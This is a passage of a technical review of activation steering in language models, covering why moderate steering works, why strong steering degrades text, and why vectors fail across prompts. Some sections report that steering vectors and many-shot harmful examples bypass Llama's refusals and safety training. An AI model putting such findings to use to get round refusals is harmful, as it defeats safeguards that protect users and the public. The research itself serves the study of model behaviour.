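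Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent answers, but it often named the wrong concept. About three quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". Steering also made Qwen give false answers to some other questions. At one setting, it answered 29 per cent of the time that it could feel its hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this at the same setting, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

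*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to the prompt. They may therefore be reacting to anything irregular, without any special access to their own activations. Macar and colleagues offer some evidence of an internal detection mechanism in Gemma. They found features soon after the injected layer that respond to pushes in many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". This mechanism is still compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularities.

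The vector's direction matters as well as its size. Lindsey also injected random vectors into Opus 4.1. The model detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at a strength of 8, and even then it detected only 9 in 100.

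## Why does a moderate push along one direction work?

Researchers have two main explanations for why a moderate push works. The first is that a small change to an activation has a roughly proportional effect on the output, so a push in the right direction changes the behaviour before it does much damage. The second is that the later layers cancel small disturbances, and steering works when it moves an activation too far for them to correct. The explanations differ on very weak pushes, which should have a small effect under the first and almost none under the second.

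### The local argument

Let f be a score for the behaviour we want, such as how strongly the model prefers "bridge" to "bank" as the next token. A standard approximation from calculus, the Taylor expansion, gives the score after a push of αv:

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α∇f·v + ½α²vᵀHv

The first term, f(h), is the score without steering. The gradient, ∇f, lists the rate at which the score rises as each coordinate of the activation increases. The dot product ∇f·v is the rate at which the score rises along the steering vector, v. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The product vᵀHv is a single number, the curvature of the score along v.

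Suppose ∇f·v is 2 and vᵀHv is −0.5. A strength of 1 changes the score by 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, and a strength of 2 changes it by 4 − 1 = 3, which is nearly proportional. At a strength of 8, the linear term is 16 and the quadratic term is −16, so the predicted change is zero. The linear term is much larger than the quadratic term when |α| is well below 2|∇f·v| / |vᵀHv|, which is 8 in this example. This limit is rough because the expansion leaves out terms in α³ and higher powers. It also depends on the vector. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that curvature differs greatly between directions.

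The linear term also explains why the direction matters. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates, so a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The cosine between them is typically about 1/64, so a push along the gradient has about 64 times the first-order effect of a random push of the same length. This fits Lindsey's finding that Claude Opus 4.1 rarely detected random vectors.

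*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a reason why a direction that is good for detecting a concept can be poor for steering. The paper treats the model's last step, from activation to token scores, as roughly linear, so adding a steering vector adds roughly the token scores that the vector would produce by itself. Steering then works if those scores favour words for the concept, but has no useful effect if they favour unrelated tokens.

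Taylor's theorem also limits how wrong the linear approximation can be. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) apply it to steering vectors derived from fine-tuning. They scale the weight change from fine-tuning by a number s and measure how fast the activation changes as s rises from zero. The steering vector is this rate of change averaged over many prompts. For any one prompt, the error of the linear approximation is at most s²/2 times a measure of the curvature. When they combined several fine-tuning changes in a way that reduced the curvature, the resulting vectors steered more accurately, as the local argument predicts. Their bound applies to s and doesn't directly give a safe value of α.

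### Why a token's probability rises and then falls

The Taylor expansion applies to any smooth function, so it can't predict what happens to particular words as the push gets larger. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out these effects for a model simple enough to solve exactly.

Their model has no layers after the steered activation. It stores an activation for each text, and a single matrix turns that activation into a score, or logit, for every token. The model then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total to get probabilities. A concept is a set of tokens, such as the lower-case letters, and no token belongs to two concepts. Each text contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token may come from another concept.

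The proof assumes that each token has one probability after all texts of its own concept and a lower one after all other texts, regardless of their exact wording. It also assumes that training was perfect, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. The researchers acknowledge that real texts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of tokens.

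The steering vector is a difference in means. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. If "bridge" has a probability of 0.2 after texts about the target concept and 0.01 after the others, M is log(0.2/0.01), or about 3. Steering changes the probability p(z) as follows:

new p(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / (the sum of p(y)e^(αM(y)) over all tokens y)

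Raising α by 1 therefore multiplies the top line for "bridge" by 20. The bottom line grows too, so what matters is how M(z) compares with the average of M over the model's current predictions:

rate of change of p(z) = p(z) × (M(z) − average M)

As α rises, probability moves to tokens with a high M, which raises the average M. A token becomes more likely while its M is above the average and less likely once the average has passed it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most tokens therefore rises to a single peak and then falls. The only exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising, and those with the lowest M, whose probability keeps falling. Tokens outside the target concept have a lower M than tokens inside it, so they peak at a smaller α.

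In an invented example with three possible next tokens, the logits are 4 for "bank", 2 + α for "Francisco" and −1 + 2α for "bridge", so their M values are 0, 1 and 2.

| α | "bank" | "Francisco" | "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The probability of "Francisco" peaks at 0.45 when α is 2.5, the point at which the average M reaches 1. Its logit keeps rising, but the logit of "bridge" rises twice as fast. As α increases, the combined probability of the two San Francisco tokens rises from 0.12 to 0.58, 0.84 and more than 0.99. This matches another of the paper's theorems, that the total probability of the target concept always increases with α along an S-shaped curve.

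The example also shows the limits of the local argument. At α = 0, the probability of "Francisco" rises by 0.10 per unit of α, so a linear estimate for α = 1 is 0.22, fairly close to the true value of 0.26. For α = 6, the linear estimate is 0.74, but the true value is 0.05.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this pattern is why steering works only within a certain range of strengths. At a strength of 2 or 3, the model in the example favours the concept but still has several words to choose from. At 6, it would write "bridge" almost every time.

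### The cost of a small push

The paper also gives a formula for how much steering raises the model's average loss on its training text. Near α = 0, the increase is α² times half the variance of M, averaged over texts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest possible loss, where the slope of a smooth loss curve is zero. Halving a small push therefore roughly halves its effect but quarters the added loss, which is the local account's best explanation of why moderate steering is worthwhile.

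*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives a similar rule without assuming perfect training. It uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, to quantify how far steering moves the output probabilities. For a small push, the divergence is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, so it also grows with the square of the steering strength.

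Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall. This holds for a perfectly trained model tested on its training text, but a real model tested on other text need not get worse. Arditi and colleagues, for example, found no decline on one set of texts after subtracting the refusal vector.

### Tests on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 real models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. They made difference-in-means vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, and steered at early, middle and late layers.

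To test the predictions about single tokens, the researchers tracked the eight tokens most likely at a strength of 200. As strength increased, most of these tokens rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. At middle and late layers, most of the tokens were related to the concept, such as "terror" and "murderous" for evil. At early layers, the tokens that rose were less often related to it. Because the researchers picked tokens that were likely under very strong steering, these results are better evidence for the rise and fall than for the claim that off-target tokens peak earlier.

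To measure the concept as a whole, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had an AI judge decide whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but they were erratic for early layers and less clean for hard concepts such as lying. The judge caused some of the exceptions. In Gemma 3 1B, the "evil" curve rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise instruction removed most of the early rise. In other cases, the model began producing punctuation instead of words for the concept.

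The prediction about loss matched the measurements best. On a million tokens of web text, loss rose in all the models as the steering strength α moved away from zero in either direction. The α² rule holds only near zero. The paper has a separate result for very large α, where the output no longer depends on the prompt.

### Plateaus

The simplified model leaves out the many layers between the edit and the output in a real transformer. Several experiments suggest that these layers resist small changes.

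Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of prompts that differed only in their last word in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a blend of the two prompts' activations, gradually shifted the blend from one prompt to the other, and measured how far the final activation moved. With "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final activation changed at a fairly steady rate. With "the street was very" and "the street was in", it hardly changed at first, changed sharply near the middle, and then hardly changed again. The flat stretches at either end are called activation plateaus.

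On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models (the largest tested had 7 billion parameters) and became sharper during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the plateaus come from training.

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. When they held the output of these blocks fixed, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the output of the attention heads fixed made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. As in the earlier study, some pairs of prompts gave nearly straight lines instead of plateaus.

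Interference from superposition may explain plateaus, because the model needs some way to remove this noise without removing real signals. If it does, small pushes in arbitrary directions should have little effect, while pushes along a concept's own direction should have more.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They turned activations towards a chosen direction without changing their length and measured the effect near the end of the model. At small angles, the effect was close to zero. They then compared difference-in-means directions, for concepts such as wealth and gender, with mixtures of two such directions. If x₁ and x₂ are the parts of a push along the two directions, they assumed that the effect depends on the following sum, with weights for how sensitive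 the model is to each direction:

w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ

When p is 2 and the weights are equal, a mixture has the same effect as a push of the same length along one direction. When p is above 2, the mixture needs a longer push. The median p was 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. At 2.3, a push along an even mixture has to be only about 5 per cent longer than a push along a single direction to leave the plateau.

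The preference for single concepts is therefore consistent but small. The researchers think they have underestimated it, because their vectors only approximate the directions the model uses. They also point out that noise removal is only one possible explanation for the plateaus. The model may be robust in a more general way, or its later layers may tend to return activations to the activation manifold, the region that activations occupy on ordinary text.

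### Steering into another basin

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues use these observations to explain steering. They propose that activations from ordinary text lie in separate basins, regions whose points the model's layers draw closer together. A small push leaves an activation in its basin, so later layers largely undo the push. A larger push moves the activation over a barrier into a neighbouring basin, where the same layers hold it in place.

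To find the basins, they moved an activation around a circle, keeping its length constant, then passed each point through a few layers and measured how fast the result changed. The result changes slowly within a basin and quickly at the barrier between two basins. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two real activations usually had a barrier between them, while artificial activations with the same averages and correlations usually shared a basin. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of at least 0.94 in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

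For refusal, they used Llama 3 8B Instruct and two questions, "Why is the sky blue?" and "How do I poison someone?" Along the refusal direction, activations from the ordinary answer and from the refusal lay in separate basins. They then asked about the sky again and steered only the first token of the reply, pushing harder than usual to move its activation into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and most of the later activations were also in the refusal basin, although the researchers had not steered them.

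This shows that steering at a single token can be enough, whereas Arditi and colleagues steered at every token. It is weaker evidence for basins, because a model's earlier words become part of its input, so a reply that begins as a refusal would probably continue as one whether or not basins exist.

The language experiment is a stronger test. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, Finlayson and colleagues subtracted the average activation on English Wikipedia from the average on Chinese Wikipedia, then added the difference to activations from English text. English, Chinese and Greek each had its own basin along these directions, and English had the largest.

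If steering works by reaching the next basin, the best strength should put the activation where movement is slowest in that basin. The researchers calculated this strength separately for each token. They compared it with adding the plain difference (α = 1), with the best single strength for a set of 1,000 other activations, and with the best strength for each token, found by trial. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese, on 10,000 tokens each of Wikipedia and other web text. The figures in brackets cover only tokens that were clearly not Chinese, leaving out neutral ones such as punctuation.

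| Choice of strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 59.2% (17.2%) | 58.6% (18.7%) |
| Best single strength | 68.1% (11.2%) | 74.8% (8.2%) |
| Slowest point in the next basin | 69.1% (10.6%) | 77.9% (6.6%) |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% (4.4%) | 82.4% (3.9%) |

On other web text, the basin method closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the best single strength and the best strength for each token. It closed only about 9 per cent on Wikipedia, the source of the text used to choose the single strength. These results support basins because the method predicted a good strength from their shape, without any tuning on the model's output. The benefit of adjusting the strength to the text doesn't by itself favour basins, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues also predict that the best strength varies with the text. The experiment covers one pair of languages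 and tests only the next token, so it doesn't show whether longer texts would stay coherent.

### What happens to very weak pushes?

If the local account is right, halving a weak push should halve its effect on the logits, however weak the push is. If the basin account is right, the effect should stay close to zero until the activation nears a barrier and then grow quickly.

Reading the steered text can't show which account is right. In the worked example, each unit of α raises the logit of "bridge" by exactly 2 relative to that of "bank", but at α = 1 the probability of "bridge" is still only 0.04. As α increases, someone reading a few answers would see no effect at first and then a fairly sudden one. The abrupt change in the Eiffel Tower experiment is therefore compatible with both accounts.

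KL divergence grows with the square of a small push, so it starts out flat even when the logits change in proportion to the push. The distance between activations, by contrast, should grow in proportion to a small push if the local account is right. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mainly used this distance, so their near-zero effects are good evidence for plateaus.

Other measurements support the local account. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that the log-odds of the preferred answer, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is its probability, change almost linearly with strength until the push becomes too large. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent time horizons, raised the strength from 0 to 1 in ten steps and fitted the results with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that a probability follows when its log-odds change linearly. The median R² over 468 fits was 0.99999,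 where 1 is a perfect fit. But R² depends mostly on the steep middle of the curve, so a small departure from linear log-odds at very weak strengths would barely lower it.

Results from AI agents are mixed. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that the effect was not proportional to steering strength. That doesn't establish that basins exist, because an effect that levels off near its maximum would give the same result without them. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports different patterns for different traits. The effects on autonomy and deference grew steadily with strength until the output collapsed, as the local account would suggest. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made the agent worse and higher ones produced a new, stable behaviour, which looks more like a move between basins.

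Which account fits better may depend on how many layers follow the edit. Plateaus become flatter with each additional layer, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim usually made their changes at layer 2, much earlier than most steering is applied. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model, which has no later layers, matched real models least well when they steered at early layers. The tokens that dominated under strong steering were generally those with the highest M only when they steered at the last layer. The local account therefore seems most reliable near the output, and the basin account seems more plausible for earlier pushes.

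## Why does a large push break the model?

A strong push damages the text because it makes the activation's direction depend more on the steering vector and less on the context. Each layer works mainly with that direction, so extremely strong steering produces the same token over and over. But the text usually breaks down well before that point, and researchers disagree about why.

### What normalisation does to a steered activation

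Activations generally get longer from layer to layer, so a transformer rescales them before using them. At the start of each attention block and each feed-forward block, a normalisation step divides the activation by a measure of its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. (Some versions also subtract the average of the coordinates.) The block computes its output from this rescaled copy and adds it to the original residual stream, which keeps its full length. Leaving the learned weights aside, a block after the edit receives:

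(h + αv) / |h + αv|

As α grows, this approaches v/|v|, which is the same for every token.

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, activations at the steered layer had a length of about 15. If |h| is 15 and v is a unit vector perpendicular to h, adding αv rotates the activation by arctan(α/15). The last column of the table shows the angle between two such tokens' activations after steering, if they were perpendicular to each other before.

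| α | Turn towards v | Size of the original part after normalisation | Angle between the two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 90° |
| 7.5 | 27° | 0.89 | 78° |
| 15 | 45° | 0.71 | 60° |
| 150 | 84° | 0.10 | 8° |

At a strength of 150, the part of the activation that carries context reaches the next block at a tenth of its usual size, and two unrelated tokens have almost the same activation. Attention heads use activations to weight earlier tokens by relevance, so little remains to distinguish those tokens.

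The context shrinks only when the normalisation step rescales the sum h + αv. The addition itself loses no information, since subtracting αv would restore h exactly. Later layers can't easily compensate for a large αv, because normalisation keeps their input about the same size however large α is. This limits how much they can add to the stream, even as αv grows.

### The limit of very strong steering

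Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens in a transformer when α grows without bound. If W is the matrix that converts the final activation into token scores, then:

scores → W · normalised(v)

For large negative strengths, −v replaces v. The prompt does not appear in this expression, so the model gives the same next-token scores after any text. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, it will pick the same one every time. This matches the string of Es from Llama and the single repeated token that Claude 3 Sonnet often produced at 100 times a feature's maximum. If the software samples at random instead, it produces a jumble of tokens drawn from one fixed distribution.

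The simplified model in the same paper has no normalisation, so its scores grow without limit and the most favoured tokens end up with all the probability. In a real transformer, the scores settle at finite values, so many tokens can keep some probability. The loss should therefore stop rising at very high strengths, and it did level off in the researchers' tests. When they steered at middle or late layers with a strength of 200, most of the highest-probability tokens were related to the concept, so the concept can survive in the scores even when the prompt hardly affects them.

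This result explains how the text ends up, but not where the damage starts. Llama's answers about the Eiffel Tower deteriorated when the push was about half the activation's length. In the table, a push of this size turns the activation by 27 degrees and leaves the original part at 89 per cent of its size. Losing a tenth of the signal probably wouldn't ruin the text by itself. The later layers may be unusually sensitive to the new direction, as the next explanation proposes.

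### The off-manifold account

According to *Why Steering Works*, a model learns to process only the kinds of activations that occur during training. A large push moves an activation outside that range, where the remaining layers process it unreliably even if it still contains much of the information about the context.

The paper measures the intended effect and the damage separately. For each question, the researchers took one answer that shows the target trait and one that shows its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review, and recorded the probability the model gave each answer at different steering strengths. The ratio of the two probabilities measures preference, which is how strongly the model leans towards the trait. Their sum measures utility, which is how well the model still works, because a working model should give some probability to both answers, whichever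 it prefers, and less to nonsense.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the log-odds of preference changed almost linearly with steering strength at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as the strength increased in either direction, and eventually levelled off too. Scaling up weight changes from fine-tuning produced similar curves, so this pattern is not specific to steering vectors.

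Those curves are measurements, but the explanation for them depends on several assumptions:

- On inputs that the model handles well, activations lie on or near the activation manifold.
- The rest of the model processes an activation less reliably the farther it is from the manifold, and this causes most of the damage.
- The steering vector is almost at right angles to the direction that represents utility, so steering affects utility only by moving activations off the manifold.

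The paper expresses the loss of reliability as a validity-decay factor, D:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

D is 1 when α equals α₀, the strength that puts the activation on the manifold, and falls towards 0 on either side. L sets how far the activation can go before D drops much, and p sets how steeply it drops. All three can differ between positive and negative strengths. The predicted curves are:

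preference log-odds = (sα + k)D(α) + c

utility log-odds = uD(α) + w

The number s measures how well the steering vector lines up with the direction for the trait, and k, c, u and w are constants.

Suppose α₀, k and c are 0, L is 4, and p and s are 1. At strengths of 1, 2 and 6, D is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, so the preference log-odds are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6. Preference rises up to a strength of 2, then falls because the decay outweighs the extra push. This could explain why Llama stopped mentioning the Eiffel Tower at high strengths.

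The formulas fit the data closely. For difference-in-means vectors, R² was between 0.95 and 0.99 for both preference and utility, on all three datasets and in both models. The lowest R² for any type of edit was 0.83.

However, a close fit is only weak evidence for the manifold. The preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the utility formula has eight, counting separate values for positive and negative strengths. Formulas this flexible can follow many smooth curves that bend and flatten. The researchers chose the form of D partly for convenience. They found α₀, L and p by fitting the curves, not by measuring how far activations were from a manifold. Normalisation also predicts that both curves level off, so their flat ends don't favour either explanation.

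Sometimes a small push slightly increased utility. The researchers suggest that the unsteered activation may not have been exactly on the manifold, and that the push moved it closer. This explanation is possible, but it conflicts with their assumption that validity falls as the strength moves away from zero. It also makes their account harder to refute, since fitting can place α₀ wherever utility peaks.

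Better evidence would come from identifying the manifold separately and then testing whether leaving it causes damage. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does part of this for tasks such as counting days of the week. In those tasks, pushing activations in a straight line gave less orderly results than moving them along a fitted manifold.

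*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a model whose layers keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code, so later layers can discard parts of a push that don't resemble ordinary activations. This model lost fluency more slowly than a standard transformer as steering strength rose, and its best concept score was higher (about 0.23 compared with 0.18). The off-manifold account predicts this result, but the new layers could also have made the model more robust in some other way.

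### Steered activations match no real prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under mild assumptions, no prompt can produce exactly the activations that steering produces.

A model has a limited vocabulary and context window, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation per token. Natural activations are therefore separate points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one point gives another only if the vector is exactly the difference between the two.

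The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation from one prompt and a natural activation from another as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough to equal its Taylor series around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weight settings that has probability zero. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one weight setting for which the two activations differ. The proof assumes that training starts from random weights and takes a finite number of steps, and it ignores the rounding of numbers inside a computer.

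The theorem covers random vectors and difference-in-means vectors. Someone could design a vector that makes a steered activation match a natural one at one token, but the two would almost surely differ again at the next token.

The result doesn't explain the working range, because it holds at every strength except zero. A push a thousandth as long as the activation misses the natural points just as surely as one a thousand times as long. Even moderate steering, which leaves the text coherent, produces activations that match no prompt. The off-manifold account concerns the region around the natural points, and a steered activation can be inside this region without matching any of them. The working range depends on how close the steered activation is to natural ones, a question Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

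They tried to recover prompts from the activations of three models with up to about a billion parameters, testing every token in the vocabulary at each position until one matched. This worked for ordinary activations but failed at the first token for every steered prompt. When they chose the nearest token instead, they usually recovered the original prompt exactly, even at high steering strengths. The steered activations therefore still contained the prompt, as we would expect if addition erases nothing. When they ran the models normally on the recovered prompts, the answers were ordinary and didn't show the steered behaviour.

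The researchers conclude that a successful steering attack doesn't show that users could get the same result with a prompt. For example, one Llama model with extra safety training resisted every attack that forced its answer to begin with "Here", but steering attacks succeeded 91 per cent of the time.

The theorem allows for a prompt that has the same effect on the text as steering, because different activations can lead to the same answer. When the researchers put 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers in the prompt, Llama 3.2 1B became much more likely to comply with harmful requests, but its activations moved farther from the steered ones. The prompt and the vector evidently bypassed the model's refusals in different ways.

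### Angle and length

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Many researchers have suspected that the extra length is what takes activations off the manifold, and some restore the original length after steering. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the two changes separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered three quarters of the way through each model, using difference-in-means vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

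Linear probes for these concepts were about as accurate when they used only an activation's direction as when they used the whole activation. Probes that used only its length did little better than guessing, so almost all the information about the concepts is in the direction.

Next, they turned every token's activation until its cosine with the steering vector reached a chosen value, γ. In one version they kept the activation's original length, and in the other they kept the length produced by adding the vector. If an activation starts at right angles to the vector, a γ of 0.7 turns it about 44 degrees, and in the second version it also becomes about 40 per cent longer.

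Both versions point the activations in the same direction, so any difference in their effects must come from the length. At high values of γ, the fixed-length version did much more damage, with larger drops in MMLU scores and larger increases in perplexity (the exponential of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text).

The researchers also changed the activations' length directly while holding γ at 0.7. Making the activations 1.2 times their original length reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with leaving their length unchanged. Scores for the intended behaviour varied by only about 2.5 percentage points over the lengths tested, so the angle determined most of the effect on behaviour. The best length may be greater than 1.2 times the original, because that was the highest factor they tried and it gave the lowest perplexity at this γ in every data split.

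Length matters even though each block normalises its input, because blocks add their outputs to the unnormalised stream. A longer activation therefore changes direction less when a later block adds to it. In the example that starts at right angles, turning the activation to a γ of 0.7 at fixed length shrinks the original part to 71 per cent of its size, while later blocks may still add outputs of the usual size. Making the activation 1.2 times as long brings the original part back to 86 per cent. This could explain why a longer activation would have more capacity for information other than the concept, as Aparin and Gaintseva suggest but don't test directly.

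However, when the researchers added the same vector to every token, restoring the original length afterwards made very little difference at any strength. This edit also changes only the length, so it is unclear why length mattered so much more when they fixed γ.

The damage may depend partly on how each method distributes the turn across tokens. A fixed addition turns short activations more than long ones, whereas a fixed γ gives every token the same final angle. Aparin and Gaintseva also tried turning every activation by the same number of degrees without changing its length. At high strengths, this raised perplexity much more than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length, even though both methods produced the same average cosine with the steering vector.

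These results suggest that extra length is not the main reason strong addition breaks a model. If it were, restoring the original length should have prevented much of the damage. But the study tested only one fairly late layer in each model, and the results might differ for more complex behaviours.

### How damage builds up over a conversation

These explanations cover a single push. In a conversation, steering repeats the push at every token, and a strength that works for the first answer can become too high later.

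Part of the reason may be how attention uses earlier tokens. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value from a token's activation. It compares the key with the activations of later tokens to set how much weight the token gets, and the value is the information passed to those later tokens. The model stores both in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Steering a token changes its keys and values in the layers after the edit, and these changes stay in the cache. When the model writes a new token, the steering affects it once through the direct push and again through the stored values of earlier steered tokens.

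Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) that these effects compound across layers and tokens until small changes cause "oversteering". They give this as the intuition behind their method, which edits the cache once, before the model starts its answer.

Attention takes a weighted average of the stored values, which limits how much they can add in any one layer. Suppose the user's message has 100 unsteered tokens and the model pays equal attention to every token. After 100 steered tokens, half of the average comes from steered values, and after 900, 90 per cent does. If the experimenter also steers the user's message, the share starts at 100 per cent and can't grow. The cache can therefore make steering stronger early in a conversation, but this effect should level off.

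Damage from steering can grow as the model generates text. If a steered model writes an awkward or repetitive sentence, that sentence stays in its context and makes more repetition likely. *LoopGuard* (2026) explains why such loops are stable even without steering. Once the text repeats, the keys and the queries compared with them repeat too, so the attention scores are almost the same as they were one cycle earlier. If attention also settles on the most recent repetitions, its output hardly changes from one step to the next, and the text keeps repeating.

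*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures the decline over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B. The researchers ran 30 conversations per method across five concepts, with follow-up questions that depended on earlier answers. They chose each method's settings on the first turn and kept the cache throughout. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

| Method | Fluent replies | Replies that express the concept |
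|---|---|---|
| No steering | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |
| Written instruction | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Difference in means | 65% → 13% | 51% → 50% |
| The paper's own vector | 98% → 83% | 95% → 98% |

The unsteered model stayed fluent, so the length of the conversation alone did not cause the damage. Steering with the paper's own method, which tries to remove irrelevant differences such as topic and style from the vector, reduced fluency much less than steering with difference in means.

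The researchers attribute the collapse under difference in means to repetition loops, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from the cache. If stored values had made the push stronger, we might expect the concept to appear in more replies, but the share of replies containing it hardly changed. This fits a repetition loop in the text somewhat better, although strengthening a push that is already too strong can also fail to make the concept more common.

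Researchers could separate the effect of the cached values from that of the text by letting a model write several steered answers, then recomputing the cache from the same text without steering. If later steered replies became fluent again, the cached values would be responsible, but if they stayed repetitive, the text would be enough to explain the problem. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* does not include this test.

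*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also describes activations drifting in length or direction as steering accumulates over many tokens. As steering strength rose, the intended effect levelled off while perplexity and repetition worsened sharply. An earlier finding, that steering only the first tokens of an answer reduces collapse, is also consistent with accumulation, but it doesn't show whether the cache or the text causes the collapse.

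### Which explanations compete?

The normalisation and off-manifold explanations are compatible. An activation that consists almost entirely of the steering vector is presumably far from anything ordinary text produces, so the large-α limit can be an extreme case of leaving the manifold. But the explanations predict different results for two vectors that turn an activation by the same angle. If the damage comes only from shrinking the context's contribution to the activation, both vectors should do about equal harm. If it comes from leaving the manifold, the vector that moves the activation farther from the manifold should do more.

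The explanations differ mainly on what happens at moderate strengths. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering makes the output worse by shifting probability towards tokens that fit the concept but not the text. This explanation doesn't depend on a manifold or on layers becoming unreliable. In the off-manifold account, the output gets worse because the remaining layers stop working properly.

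The simplified model predicts that the target concept becomes steadily more likely as the push grows, while the off-manifold account allows it to become less likely again. The steered model stops mentioning the Eiffel Tower at high strengths, which is evidence against the simplified model but doesn't establish that a manifold is responsible. When α is very large, a real transformer may give a word fragment or punctuation mark a higher probability than any word for the concept, which would also make the mentions disappear.

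Accumulation can occur under any of these explanations, since it concerns what happens after the first steered token. The proof that steered activations match no prompt is also compatible with all of them, and it can't help us choose between them because it applies whether or not the push works.

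## Why does the same vector fail on other prompts and models?

A steering vector can fail even at moderate strength because its effect depends on the prompt and the model. On some prompts, it pushes the model away from the intended behaviour. Early studies mostly reported averages, which can hide these reversals.

### Averages and individual prompts

Suppose we want a vector to make a model answer "Yes", and we measure the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". If steering raises this difference by 2 on 70 per cent of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30 per cent, the average change is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. The vector looks effective on average, although it pushes the model towards "No" on 30 per cent of the prompts.

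In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each prompt separately. They tested difference-in-means vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit difference between the intended answer and the other answer. A steep upward slope means the vector works well, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

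The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of them were negative. Judging by their median slope, many behaviours could not be steered at all. The researchers suggest that some datasets may have been too small or too poor in quality. The model also may not represent these behaviours as directions, or it may represent what people consider one behaviour as several.

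Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, got similar results on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. At α = 1, steering shifted the model in the intended direction on average, but in the wrong direction on about a third of prompts. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Braun and colleagues counted even very small shifts in the wrong direction, many of which may not have changed the model's answer. But a vector unrelated to the behaviour would also shift the model the wrong way on about half of prompts, so a vector with a rate near 50 per cent gives no reliable control.

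Some of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that the intended answer was equally often A or B, and equally often "Yes" or "No", but the vectors still worked better for some answers than for others. The corrigibility vector had more effect when the corrigible answer was B, while a self-awareness vector had more effect when the intended answer was A. The format explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

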